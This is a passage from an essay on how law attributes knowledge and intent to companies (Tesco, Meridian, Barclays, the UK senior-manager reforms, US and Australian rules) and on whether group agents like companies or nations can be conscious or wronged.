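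Tesco had a defence if the offence was another person's fault and Tesco had taken all reasonable precautions. It had sent Clement on a six-day management course and a half-day course about the relevant Act, and a branch inspector visited the shop every week. Clement was four levels below the board, under a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director. The Lords had to decide whether his carelessness counted as Tesco's. They held that it did not, and allowed the appeal.

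Lord Reid said that someone who acts as the company does more than represent it, because "his mind is the mind of the company". Normally only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers have this position. The board can give it to someone else by delegating full discretion to act independently of instructions. Having some discretion over how to carry out orders is not enough.

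The prosecution had argued that "Clement is king" in his own shop, and that on Tesco's argument the law would hold a village shopkeeper to a higher standard than a chain. Hansard (1971) records an MP's complaint that nobody had expected a large company to escape by blaming a manager. On these facts the result seems fair, since Tesco had done a lot to prevent the mistake. But as Lord Reid said, the test does not depend on how serious the offence is. A company with hundreds of managers like Clement could therefore escape conviction for much more serious offences.

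### Who has to know, and for what purpose

The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) took a different approach. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong company, secretly used its funds to help buy 49 per cent of a New Zealand company whose cash they and their associates wanted. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had a substantial holding in a listed company to disclose it. Meridian did not disclose its holding, and argued that it had not known about it because its board and managing director had not.

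Lord Hoffmann set out three kinds of rule. Primary rules come from the company's constitution and company law. Under them, for example, a board resolution counts as the company's decision. General rules of agency and vicarious liability let the company act through its staff. When neither would give effect to a particular law, a court has to devise a special rule by asking whose knowledge the law was meant to cover. The New Zealand law was meant to make buyers reveal themselves, and a company could have avoided doing so by keeping its board ignorant. The knowledge of the person who bought the shares with the company's authority was therefore enough, whether or not he was its directing mind.

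On this approach, the relevant person may be quite junior. Walker describes the 1993 prosecution of another Tesco company for selling a video with an 18 certificate to a boy of 14. The company had a defence if it had no reason to think he was under 18. The court looked at what the till attendant knew. The directors had never seen the boy, so if their knowledge had been the test, the defence would have protected every large shop.

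English judges have seldom gone this far when a crime requires a guilty mind. In 2011, the Court of Appeal refused to attribute to a paper company the state of mind of the manager it had put in charge of its environmental duties. The limits of the older test became most obvious when prosecutors tried to convict a bank.

During the 2008 financial crisis, Barclays wanted to avoid a government rescue, and investors from Qatar agreed to provide some of the new capital it needed. *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), a High Court judgment, sets out the prosecutors' allegations. Barclays announced that it was paying the investors a commission of 1.5 per cent on the first investment, but the investors had insisted on 3.25 per cent. The prosecutors alleged that senior executives had disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advice, and had used a second agreement, for £280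 million, in a later round. The executives denied any dishonesty, and the four who stood trial were all acquitted.

A judge had dismissed the charges against the bank itself in May 2018, and the High Court refused to reinstate them. Both judges assumed for the sake of argument that the allegations were true. The executives had authority to negotiate with the investors, but only the board and two committees could commit the bank to raising the capital, as Chambers' *Corporate criminal liability and the Barclays judgements* explains. The board did not know about the extra commission. The executives were therefore not the bank's directing mind for this transaction, even though they included its chief executive.

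Under this test, the board's ignorance helped the bank's defence, even though, on the prosecutors' account, the executives had kept the true commission from the board. Lord Justice Davis accepted that the complaint that the test favours large companies had some force. He replied that the test gives a degree of certainty, and that criminal law is about culpability, whereas civil courts are mainly concerned with compensation. But a chief executive usually has more influence over what a bank does than a committee that sees only the papers put before it. The judgment follows the bank's formal decision-making rules very closely, so it may face the same objection as French's account of policy at Gulf Oil, that a company's real practice may differ from its charter.

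### From directors to senior managers

Parliament changed the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under the new test, which took effect on 26 December 2023, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery, money laundering or many other economic crimes if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The test applies regardless of the manager's job title or the company's size.

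A manager can act "within authority" even if nobody authorised the fraud itself. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, the act need only be of a type that the manager was generally authorised to carry out, or that someone in that position would ordinarily carry out. For example, a finance director who lies in the annual accounts is still doing part of a finance director's job. Prosecutors need not show that anyone else at the company approved of the lie or knew about it. This test would probably have been enough to put Barclays on trial, since negotiating with investors was the executives' job, but the bank could have been guilty only if one of them was.

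The same Act created a separate offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits it if an employee, agent or other person who provides services for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. "Large" means having at least two of the following: a turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The fraudster can be very junior, and senior management need not have been at fault. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

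A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), proposed extending the senior-manager rule to all crimes. Parliament did so in section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). The factsheet argues that the old test was unfair to small firms, whose one or two directors usually oversee everything and are easy to identify. It also claims that the change would cost businesses little because it "largely" put existing law into statute. That description is hard to reconcile with the Barclays case, or with the factsheet's statement that prosecutors had struggled to find anyone in a large company who met the old test.

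Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (February 2026) says the firm knew of no publicised case under the 2023 version of the rule. The Serious Fraud Office was looking for one, but no court had yet ruled on how senior someone must be to count as a senior manager.

Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that good procedures are no defence to a charge based on that section. Tesco escaped conviction because it had trained and supervised Clement, but a company whose senior manager commits a crime at work can now be guilty however well it trained and supervised them. McNeill, in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, reports the further complaint that the manager need not have intended to benefit the company. If a finance director inflates the profits to get a larger bonus, the company may be both the victim of the crime and guilty of it. It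 seems strange to call this the company's own wrongdoing when the director was working against it.

### The American and Australian alternatives

Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld a law of this kind in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under this rule, prosecutors would not need to ask how senior Clement was, but they would still have to find one employee who had committed the crime.

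In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court relaxed even this requirement. American banks had to report any customer's cash transaction above $10,000. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, James McDonough withdrew more than that on 31 occasions by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals. A grand jury indicted McDonough, the bank and three of its employees.

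The bank was guilty only if it had wilfully broken the law. A teller who handed over the cash might not have known that the law required a report when the cheques were small, while someone who understood the law might have known nothing about McDonough. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to avoid liability by doing so. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, the court also held that a company's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties could show that it had acted wilfully.

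Other judges have been reluctant to extend the doctrine. In a 2009 civil case against tobacco companies, the federal appeals court in Washington doubted that a company's intent to deceive could be assembled from different employees' states of mind. The following year the same court overturned a verdict that a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims. The jury had been allowed to combine innocent pieces of information held by employees who might never have spoken to one another, and the court thought this could make a company liable for fraud even if no one had acted dishonestly.

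Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 allows prosecutors to attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted a crime requiring that state of mind. They can prove the authorisation or permission in the traditional way, through the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company had a "corporate culture" that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture broadly, as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it.

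A court may consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have approved. This covers companies whose written rules forbid something that everyone knows the managers want. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, perhaps because the prevailing attitude in a department is harder to prove than the contents of one email.

### Three employees and a box of toys

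To see how the rules differ, suppose that it is a crime to knowingly sell toddlers' toys coated in lead paint, and that a company has sold 10,000 such toys.

- A buyer knows that the factory has started using a paint called K7 on one line of wooden bricks, but not that K7 contains lead or that the bricks are for toddlers.
- A laboratory technician knows that K7 contains lead, having tested it for garden furniture, but not that the factory uses it on bricks.
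- A salesperson knows that the bricks are for toddlers, but not which paint is on them.

| Rule | What prosecutors must prove | Is the company guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (England) | Someone with the board's full discretion knew | No |
| Senior manager (UK, 2023 and 2026) | A senior manager committed the crime | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Someone working for the company committed fraud to benefit it or its clients | No |
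| Any employee (United States) | One employee committed the crime at work | No |
| Collective knowledge (United States) | Employees together knew all the facts | Yes, if knowledge is enough |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | The company's culture encouraged or tolerated the crime, or did not require obedience to the law | It depends on why nobody connected the facts |

The British reforms make no difference here. They allow more people's guilt to make the company guilty, but no one in this case is guilty, and no one would be even if all three employees were senior managers. A court following *Meridian* could choose the employee whose knowledge best served the purpose of the law, but none of the three knows enough. Parliament could avoid the problem by making it a crime to sell such toys whatever anyone knew, but this would also convict companies that had been careful.

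Now suppose the head of the toy division hears all three facts at a meeting and tells the staff to keep selling. The company would be guilty under the American rule about employees, and also under the 2026 Act if toys are a substantial part of its business. It might still not be guilty under the directing-mind test, unless the board had given the division head full discretion over what to sell.

The English test treats what a company's leaders know and intend as what the company knows and intends. This suits a small firm run by its owner, and it resembles Hobbes's view that a group is one agent because it has one representative. It suits a company much less well if, as Simon argued, most of a decision takes shape in other people's reports before it reaches the top. The senior-manager rule covers more people, but one of them must still have committed the whole crime.

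The doctrine of collective knowledge treats a company as knowing whatever its employees know between them. The *Palau*'s navigators also held separate pieces of information, but the plotter drew their three bearings on one chart, and the ship steered by the result. On a functionalist view, this is why one might say the team knew where the ship was. The facts about the toys, however, were never combined in a report, a meeting or a decision, so they could not guide what the company did. It would be more accurate to say that the company could easily have found out than that it knew.

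Adding up states of mind also works only for knowledge. Whatever people know is true, so two pieces of knowledge cannot contradict each other, but beliefs and intentions can. If one technician believes that K7 is safe and another believes that it is not, adding their beliefs together would make the company believe both. The three judges could try to resolve their contradiction with a better voting procedure, but simple addition provides no way to resolve one. This supports the American judges who accept that companies can have collective knowledge but doubt that they can have collective intent.

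Under Australia's provisions, a company's state of mind depends partly on its policies and habits. In the toy case, a court would ask why the technician's result went no further. If managers had discouraged staff from circulating bad results, the company would seem to be at fault even though none of the three employees was. If it had a sensible warning system and one message went astray, it would seem merely unlucky. This rule is the closest of all to French's and Hess's accounts, in which a company's commitments can differ from those of its staff. The defence of reasonable procedures in British law also depends on how the company is organised, but an individual must first have committed a fraud.

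However, a company's culture can tolerate an offence without the company knowing about it. The managers who discouraged bad news may have had no idea that it would ever concern lead. Their company was reckless or negligent about what it was selling, and a law that treats this as knowledge may punish it for something worse than it did. The Australian Code deals with negligence more directly, by allowing a court to find a company negligent based on its employees' conduct as a whole, even if no individual employee was negligent.

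### Are these only ways of assigning liability?

One could object that we learn nothing about minds from any of this. In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply to it. On this view, to say that Meridian knew about its shares means only that a court should treat it as though it did. If the law had served a different purpose, the court might have found that Meridian did not know, even though nothing inside the company would have been different. Similarly, the senior-manager rule began to cover all crimes on 29 June 2026, but this presumably did not change the state of mind of any British company.

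The boundaries of legal companies are also partly a matter of convenience. Walker discusses the *Coral Rose*, a ship owned by a company set up only to own it. The company's parent, Marc Rich, had lent it all the money to buy and repair the ship, but the Court of Appeal still refused to treat the subsidiary as Marc Rich's agent. A business can divide itself into dozens of legal persons in this way to limit its risks, even if one group of managers makes all the decisions, so a separate legal person need not have a separate mind.

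The objection succeeds against anyone who infers from a conviction that the company had a guilty mind. Realists about group agents don't have to infer this, because their claim is about organisations, and an organisation may consist of one legal company, several or none. Legal rules about individuals also vary, since a ten-year-old can commit a crime in England but not in many other countries. That difference doesn't show that children's intentions depend on where they live.

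Judges also seem to look for facts that exist independently of legal rules. In *El Ajou*, a civil case of 1993, a company received the proceeds of a fraud through its chairman, who took no part in its general management. The board had passed no resolution giving him control of the transaction, but the Court of Appeal found that he had it in practice and attributed his knowledge to the company. A reductionist can accept this finding, since it concerns what one man knew and what his colleagues let him do. The corporate culture provisions are harder for a reductionist to explain, because a practice of ignoring bad news can outlast everyone who started it. A reductionist could still say that the practice consists of what the present employees expect of one another, and that fining the company is a way to get their managers to change it.

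## Is the United States conscious? How much of a mind a group agent has

A court that fines a company may ask what the company knew and intended, but it doesn't ask whether the fine causes it pain. A company might have beliefs and goals without feeling anything, and if it feels nothing, it may have no claim to good treatment for its own sake. Philosophers therefore ask separately whether a group has beliefs and goals, whether it is conscious, and whether anyone can wrong it.

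The phrase "what it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not to be a table. Philosophers call this kind of experience phenomenal consciousness. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) distinguishes experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use and report it. Group agents can be aware, as when the FBI is aware of some fact in an investigation. List's university even has a state like sleep during the holidays, when its offices close and only an emergency, such as a scandal in the press, will prompt it to act. These examples don't show that either organization feels anything.

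Velasquez denies that something can have beliefs without having experiences. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), he argued in 2003 that people's intentions are real because they reside in conscious minds, whereas a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, a company that feels nothing has no goals. Under the functional test of agency, a state counts as a goal because of what it does, so whether the company feels anything is a separate question.

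### From rabbits to a nation

Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, without any immaterial soul. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists ought to accept the conclusion in the title. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious, since their bodies and brains are a lot like ours.
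2. Aliens who behaved much as people do would also be conscious, even if they were built very differently.
3. Such aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or brains made of smaller animals, so a conscious being need not have one continuous body.
4. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.
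5. The United States is therefore probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. A supersquid's brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. It can send the tentacles off to hunt separately and still think with all of them. Supersquids also write about their emotions and dreams. An anthead looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare's work, although no single insect knows who he was.

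For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel describes the United States as a planet-sized alien might see it. It consumes bananas and cars, its army goes around mountains without crashing into them, and it watches space for dangerous asteroids. It also monitors itself, since the Census Bureau counts its people and the Pentagon keeps track of the army.

The people of the United States also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The United States has only about 300 million people, but a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is also 100 trillion (300 million × 100 million ÷ 300).

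This estimate is generous, because a million people watching the same broadcast all receive the same information. Quantity alone also can't settle whether the country is conscious. List notes that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but, as far as anyone knows, does not produce consciousness. Schwitzgebel agrees that a huge computer download would not be conscious, and his argument relies more on the country's organised, flexible responses to threats and opportunities.

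The comparison between the aliens and the country also has a gap. We would believe that supersquids are conscious because they describe their experiences, and we believe that rabbits are because they resemble us physically, but the United States does neither. Schwitzgebel tries to fill this gap with squidbits, which have detachable limbs but are only about as intelligent as rabbits. It would seem arbitrary to say that rabbits are conscious but squidbits are not. However, a squidbit resembles a supersquid roughly as a rabbit resembles a person, and supersquids can tell us about their experiences. No country resembles a creature that can do this, and official statements describe a country's policies, not what it is like to be the country.

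Many philosophers think a person's consciousness reduces to brain states, but few of them conclude that the person is not conscious. So reductionists cannot dismiss the argument just by pointing out that individual Americans do everything the United States does.

### Ways to avoid the conclusion

Hilary Putnam proposed in 1965 that a being that feels pain cannot have parts that separately feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single being that feels pain, but gave no other reason for the rule. Ned Block challenged the rule by imagining that tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each took over the work of one neuron. You would go on talking about your experiences as before, but under Putnam's rule you would no longer have any.

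The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a similar rule. It holds that consciousness depends on how integrated a system is, meaning how much its parts affect one another as a whole. If one such system lies inside another, only the more integrated one is conscious. A person's brain is presumably more integrated than a country, so people are conscious and the country is not. In objection, Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot questions that the electorate becomes almost as integrated as a voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make the electorate more integrated than the brains of its voters, who would all become unconscious but carry on as usual.

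Kammerer defends a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). The rule excludes a group from being conscious only if the group's conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule is ad hoc, may not exclude actual groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend on the details of its members' inner workings.

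Another approach is to compare the links between people with those between neurons. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires fast, precisely timed activity across the brain, which conversations and emails cannot match. But this requirement would also rule out consciousness in a planet-sized alien, however intelligent, whose signals took hours to cross its brain.

David Chalmers suggested a more serious difference, without endorsing it. Most of the country's intelligence may come from within its people, and little from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth controlled by two little people who sit in its hump and talk to each other. The mammoth could discuss Shakespeare only because the little people could. He answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do, and that specialised parts of the human brain also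 do much of their work separately. The size of the population does not fully answer Chalmers, because each American is still much more intelligent than the links between them require. Huebner has a similar reason for refusing to credit a group with a mind when its members can already do what it does.

A materialist could also insist that only neurons, or something very like them, can produce experience. Block found it absurd that the people of China would form a conscious being if they passed messages in the pattern of a brain. However, strictly requiring neurons would also exclude the supersquids and antheads, and it is hard to say what counts as "very like" a neuron without relying again on the features that the United States seems to have.

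One can also accept the conclusion. Schwitzgebel thinks its strangeness is poor evidence against it, since modern physics is strange too. But he is not sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious or only challenged materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes it. His blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) discusses Pettit's milder position. In 2018 Pettit accepted some form of group consciousness but hoped to avoid anything too "challenging and mysterious", and Schwitzgebel finds it unclear exactly what this commits Pettit to.

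### How integrated is a group?

List argues that group agents probably have little or no experience. His main argument uses integrated information theory but does not rely on its rule about systems inside other systems. The theory measures integration by Φ (phi). In the simplified version that List uses, we divide a system into two parts, put one part in a random state, and measure how uncertain this makes the next state of the other. We then do the same in the other direction and add the two results. Φ is the total for the weakest division, which is the one with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller part.

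Suppose four people sit in a circle, each holding up a red or green card, and every minute they all use the same rule to choose their next card. Setting someone's card at random means choosing it by a coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty.

| Rule | Weakest division | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Each person changes colour | Any division | 0 bits |
| Each person copies whoever sits opposite | One opposite pair from the other | 0 bits |
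| Each person copies the neighbour on the left | Two neighbours from the other two | 2 bits |

Under the last rule, one person in each half copies someone in the other half, so tossing coins in either half adds one bit of uncertainty to the other. A circle of a thousand people following this rule would still have a Φ of 2 bits. A system can therefore be very large and pass on a lot of information without being highly integrated.

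List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a real organisation. Companies and states have departments whose members depend more on one another than on people in other departments, a little like the pairs in the circle. If some directors on a board began to act at random, the others would still act in a fairly orderly way. And much of an organisation's information processing happens inside individuals, as in Chalmers's suggestion. List concludes that a group agent's Φ would be far below that of a rat or a mouse.

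The point about directors is the least convincing. Φ depends on how much one part's behaviour varies with the other's, and the behaviour of sensible directors may be orderly and still vary a great deal with what their colleagues say. The point about departments is stronger, but it counts more against a country than against a small committee.

Nobody can yet check these estimates by calculating Φ for a company or a country, because the calculation requires a complete map of which parts affect which and is probably not feasible for a large system. Researchers test brains indirectly by sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and recording the response. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place in a conscious person, but stays local or becomes uniform when someone loses consciousness. One could look for a similar difference in organisations. If a small disturbance in one office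 regularly caused widespread and varied changes in the others, List's estimate would look too low.

List's conclusion would also be in doubt if integrated information theory were wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that does mechanical number-crunching and does not seem conscious, yet has a very high Φ. This suggests that integration is not sufficient for consciousness, but List's argument requires only that it be necessary. Global workspace theory, a rival, is a bigger problem because it links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts and sends it to all the others, and an organisation could well have one. List objects that global workspace theory explains awareness but not experience, though one might say the same of Φ.

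In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly. Kramer thinks groups could, at least in principle, be integrated enough to be conscious, but that their consciousness would probably differ substantially from a person's.

### What people say about companies

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) studied whether ordinary people distinguish between a company's thoughts and its feelings. They asked people to rate sentences about a company called Acme on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the test with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The table gives average ratings for some of the sentences.

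| Acme Corporation... | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have a concept of experience and deny experience to groups because of what groups are made of. Sytsma and Machery suggest that people may have been thinking only of what companies can do. A company cannot smile or wag its tail, so it seems odd to call it joyful. In a separate test, 22 people gave "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" an average of 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" an average of 6.7, a distinction people can make without a concept of experience.

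Knobe and Prinz also found that "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. But only the first sentence ends by saying what Acme regrets, which might make it sound more natural. Sytsma and Machery moved this ending to the sentence with "feeling" and did the same for "upset". The sentences with "feeling" then scored slightly higher, which they took as evidence that the endings had produced the original result. However, their sentences were no better matched than the originals, so it helps to combine the two experiments.

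| | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with the ending | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Regret, without it | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Upset, with the ending | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Upset, without it | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |

In every row, the rating is lower with "feeling". This favours Knobe and Prinz, although each row compares different groups of people. Sytsma and Machery then ran a fairer test with 48 people. In their story, Acme ran short of cash and stopped its projects to reflect on its mistakes, and a stockbroker called this depression. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1 and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" scored 4.0. A test of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

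Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally take such sentences to be about a group's members, much as "the team is sad" may mean that the players are sad. But this does not seem to explain everything people say about groups. People tend to call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones. Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same pattern for groups, even when people attributed the intentions to the group and not to its members.

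List also cites a 2010 study suggesting that the intuition that groups feel nothing is partly specific to certain cultures. None of these experiments can settle whether companies feel anything, but they make it risky to assume that everyone shares that intuition.

### Whether anyone can wrong a company

List and Pettit argue that group agents should be responsible for what they do but should not have the same rights as people. An oil company should answer for its spills, but it should have only the rights that individuals' rights and interests justify, such as the right to make contracts, which helps individuals. List applies this to *Citizens United* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to companies' political spending. On List and Pettit's view, companies should have this protection only if it is good for individuals.

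A 2012 *Episteme* symposium on List and Pettit's book included objections to this position. *The normative standing of group agents* finds support for their view that groups are fit to hold rights and responsibilities, but disputes their account of the value of granting them. List reports that critics, including Briggs in that symposium, also wanted a better justification for treating groups and people differently. If companies and people are agents in the same sense, it is not obvious why only people should matter for their own sake.

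List answers that an agent must be capable of experience to matter for its own sake, so companies' moral status depends on the estimate of their Φ. List and Pettit could instead point to the power of large companies, which is a good reason to restrict companies' rights whether or not they feel anything. But this would not show that companies don't matter for their own sake, since powerful people still matter for their own sake.

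Some philosophers think that agency alone gives something a degree of moral standing. Anything with goals can fail to achieve them, so perhaps it can be harmed without feeling pain. Pettit's idea of a person may lead to a similar conclusion. In *Groups with minds of their own making*, Townsend explains that for Pettit a person is an agent that can make up its mind and speak for itself, whatever it is made of. A company does this when it corrects contradictions in its votes and makes promises through a spokesperson. If people deserve respect for these abilities, companies would seem to deserve some too. Townsend objects that Pettit treats making up one's mind as regulating one's attitudes, which does not adequately capture how people understand themselves.

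Suppose all the members of a charity vote to close it. They have paid its debts, nobody needs its help any more, and none of them will miss it. Few people would think the charity was a victim, though one might expect it to be if agency alone gave it moral standing. Someone who thinks agency is enough could reply that the charity consented, because the members' vote was its own decision. A better test would be a government closing the charity against its will, but then the members would usually have a complaint of their own, and it would be hard to tell whether the charity had a separate one.

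*Zombies Incorporated* argues that ordinary agents deserve a kind of moral concern that companies do not, so companies cannot be ordinary agents. It calls them "zombie agents", which mimic real agents but plausibly have no experience. List would say that companies are real agents, but that agency is not what makes something deserve this concern. Both views assume that companies feel little or nothing. Other philosophers reply that we do not know this, and that the moral stakes are too high to assume it.

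A company might be responsible for its actions even if nobody could wrong it. List regards organisations and AI systems as two kinds of artificial agent, one made of people and the other of electronics. List holds in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that an agent has free will if it acts on its beliefs and goals, has alternatives, and those beliefs and goals cause its actions. In the talk *Are group agents conscious*, List suggests that organisations might have free will too. Gulf would have had free will in joining the uranium cartel if it could have stayed out and its own goals had made the difference, whether or not it felt anything.

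In *From Trust to Corporate Agency* (2026), Tallant and Pouryousefi reached a similar conclusion about responsibility with a different argument. Philosophers generally hold that trust is more than reliance, and that we can trust only moral agents. For example, a driver relies on a car but trusts a friend to return it. People also talk, act and theorise as though they trust companies. Tallant and Pouryousefi argue that this practice justifies believing that companies are moral agents.

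The practice may be mistaken, however, or people may really be trusting someone in the company. When Continental paid its first $65 bonus, its employees may have begun to trust either the airline or Bethune. If he had left and the next managers had stopped paying, the employees might have felt that Continental had betrayed them, whoever was in charge. If they would have felt that way, then they trusted the company. Even so, the argument would show at most that Continental could wrong its employees, and they might still be unable to wrong Continental.
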